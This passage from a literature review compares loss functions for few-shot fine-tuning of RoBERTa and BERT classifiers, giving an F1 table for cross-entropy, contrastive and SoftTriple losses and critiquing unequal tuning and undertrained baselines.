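The closest few-shot comparison comes from Sosnowski, Wróblewska and colleagues (2022), in *Distance Metric Learning Loss Functions in Few-Shot Scenarios of Supervised Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on seven classification tasks, with 40 runs per result, using cross-entropy alone, with the supervised contrastive loss, and with SoftTriple. SoftTriple learns several reference vectors for each class and pulls each text towards the vectors for its own class. The table gives F1 averaged over the seven tasks.

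| Labels | Cross-entropy | With contrastive loss | With SoftTriple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.6 | 65.2 | 67.8 |
| 100 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| 1,000 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 90.3 |

SoftTriple's results also varied less than those of plain cross-entropy, on all seven tasks with 20 labels and on six of the seven with 100 labels. On SST-2 with 100 labels, the standard deviation was 1.8 points with SoftTriple and 5.5 with cross-entropy. With forty runs, this is better evidence on stability than most few-shot studies offer.

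The cross-entropy baseline was probably undertrained, though. With 20 labels, the best setting was 128 passes, the longest Sosnowski and colleagues tried, which is only 128 updates with batches of 64. Longer training might have closed part of the gap. The tuning was also unequal, since cross-entropy had 12 combinations of settings and SoftTriple's grid had 4,200 more for its own settings. SoftTriple's advantage shrinks quickly with more data. In *Applying SoftTriple Loss for Supervised Language Model Fine Tuning* (2021), the gain for the smaller RoBERTa was 0.78 points with 1,000 examples and 0.04 on datasets of over 50,000.

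Recent comparisons use more labels and mostly find small differences. Sharma, Agarwal and Kumar (2026), in *G-Loss*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT with three seeds on five datasets with about 3,000 to 10,000 training texts. Adding the contrastive loss changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.4 points. Their own added loss, which hides some labels in each batch and infers them from similar texts, raised accuracy on film reviews from 85.6% to 86.6%.

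For marking names in many languages, *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.575 for cross-entropy, 0.585 for focal loss and 0.046 for a contrastive loss used alone, which failed to train properly. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) classifies replacements for cross-entropy in larger language models by how strongly they adjust the model's predictions for words it gives low probability.

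None of these studies tests squared error or squentropy, and no study up to 2026 appears to have compared either with cross-entropy on a language model fine-tuned with 16 to 1,000 labels. The closest evidence of a benefit is squentropy's gain on MRPC, which has 3,700 examples.

Neither loss would remove the random head, so the damage to pre-trained features that Kumar and colleagues described could still occur.
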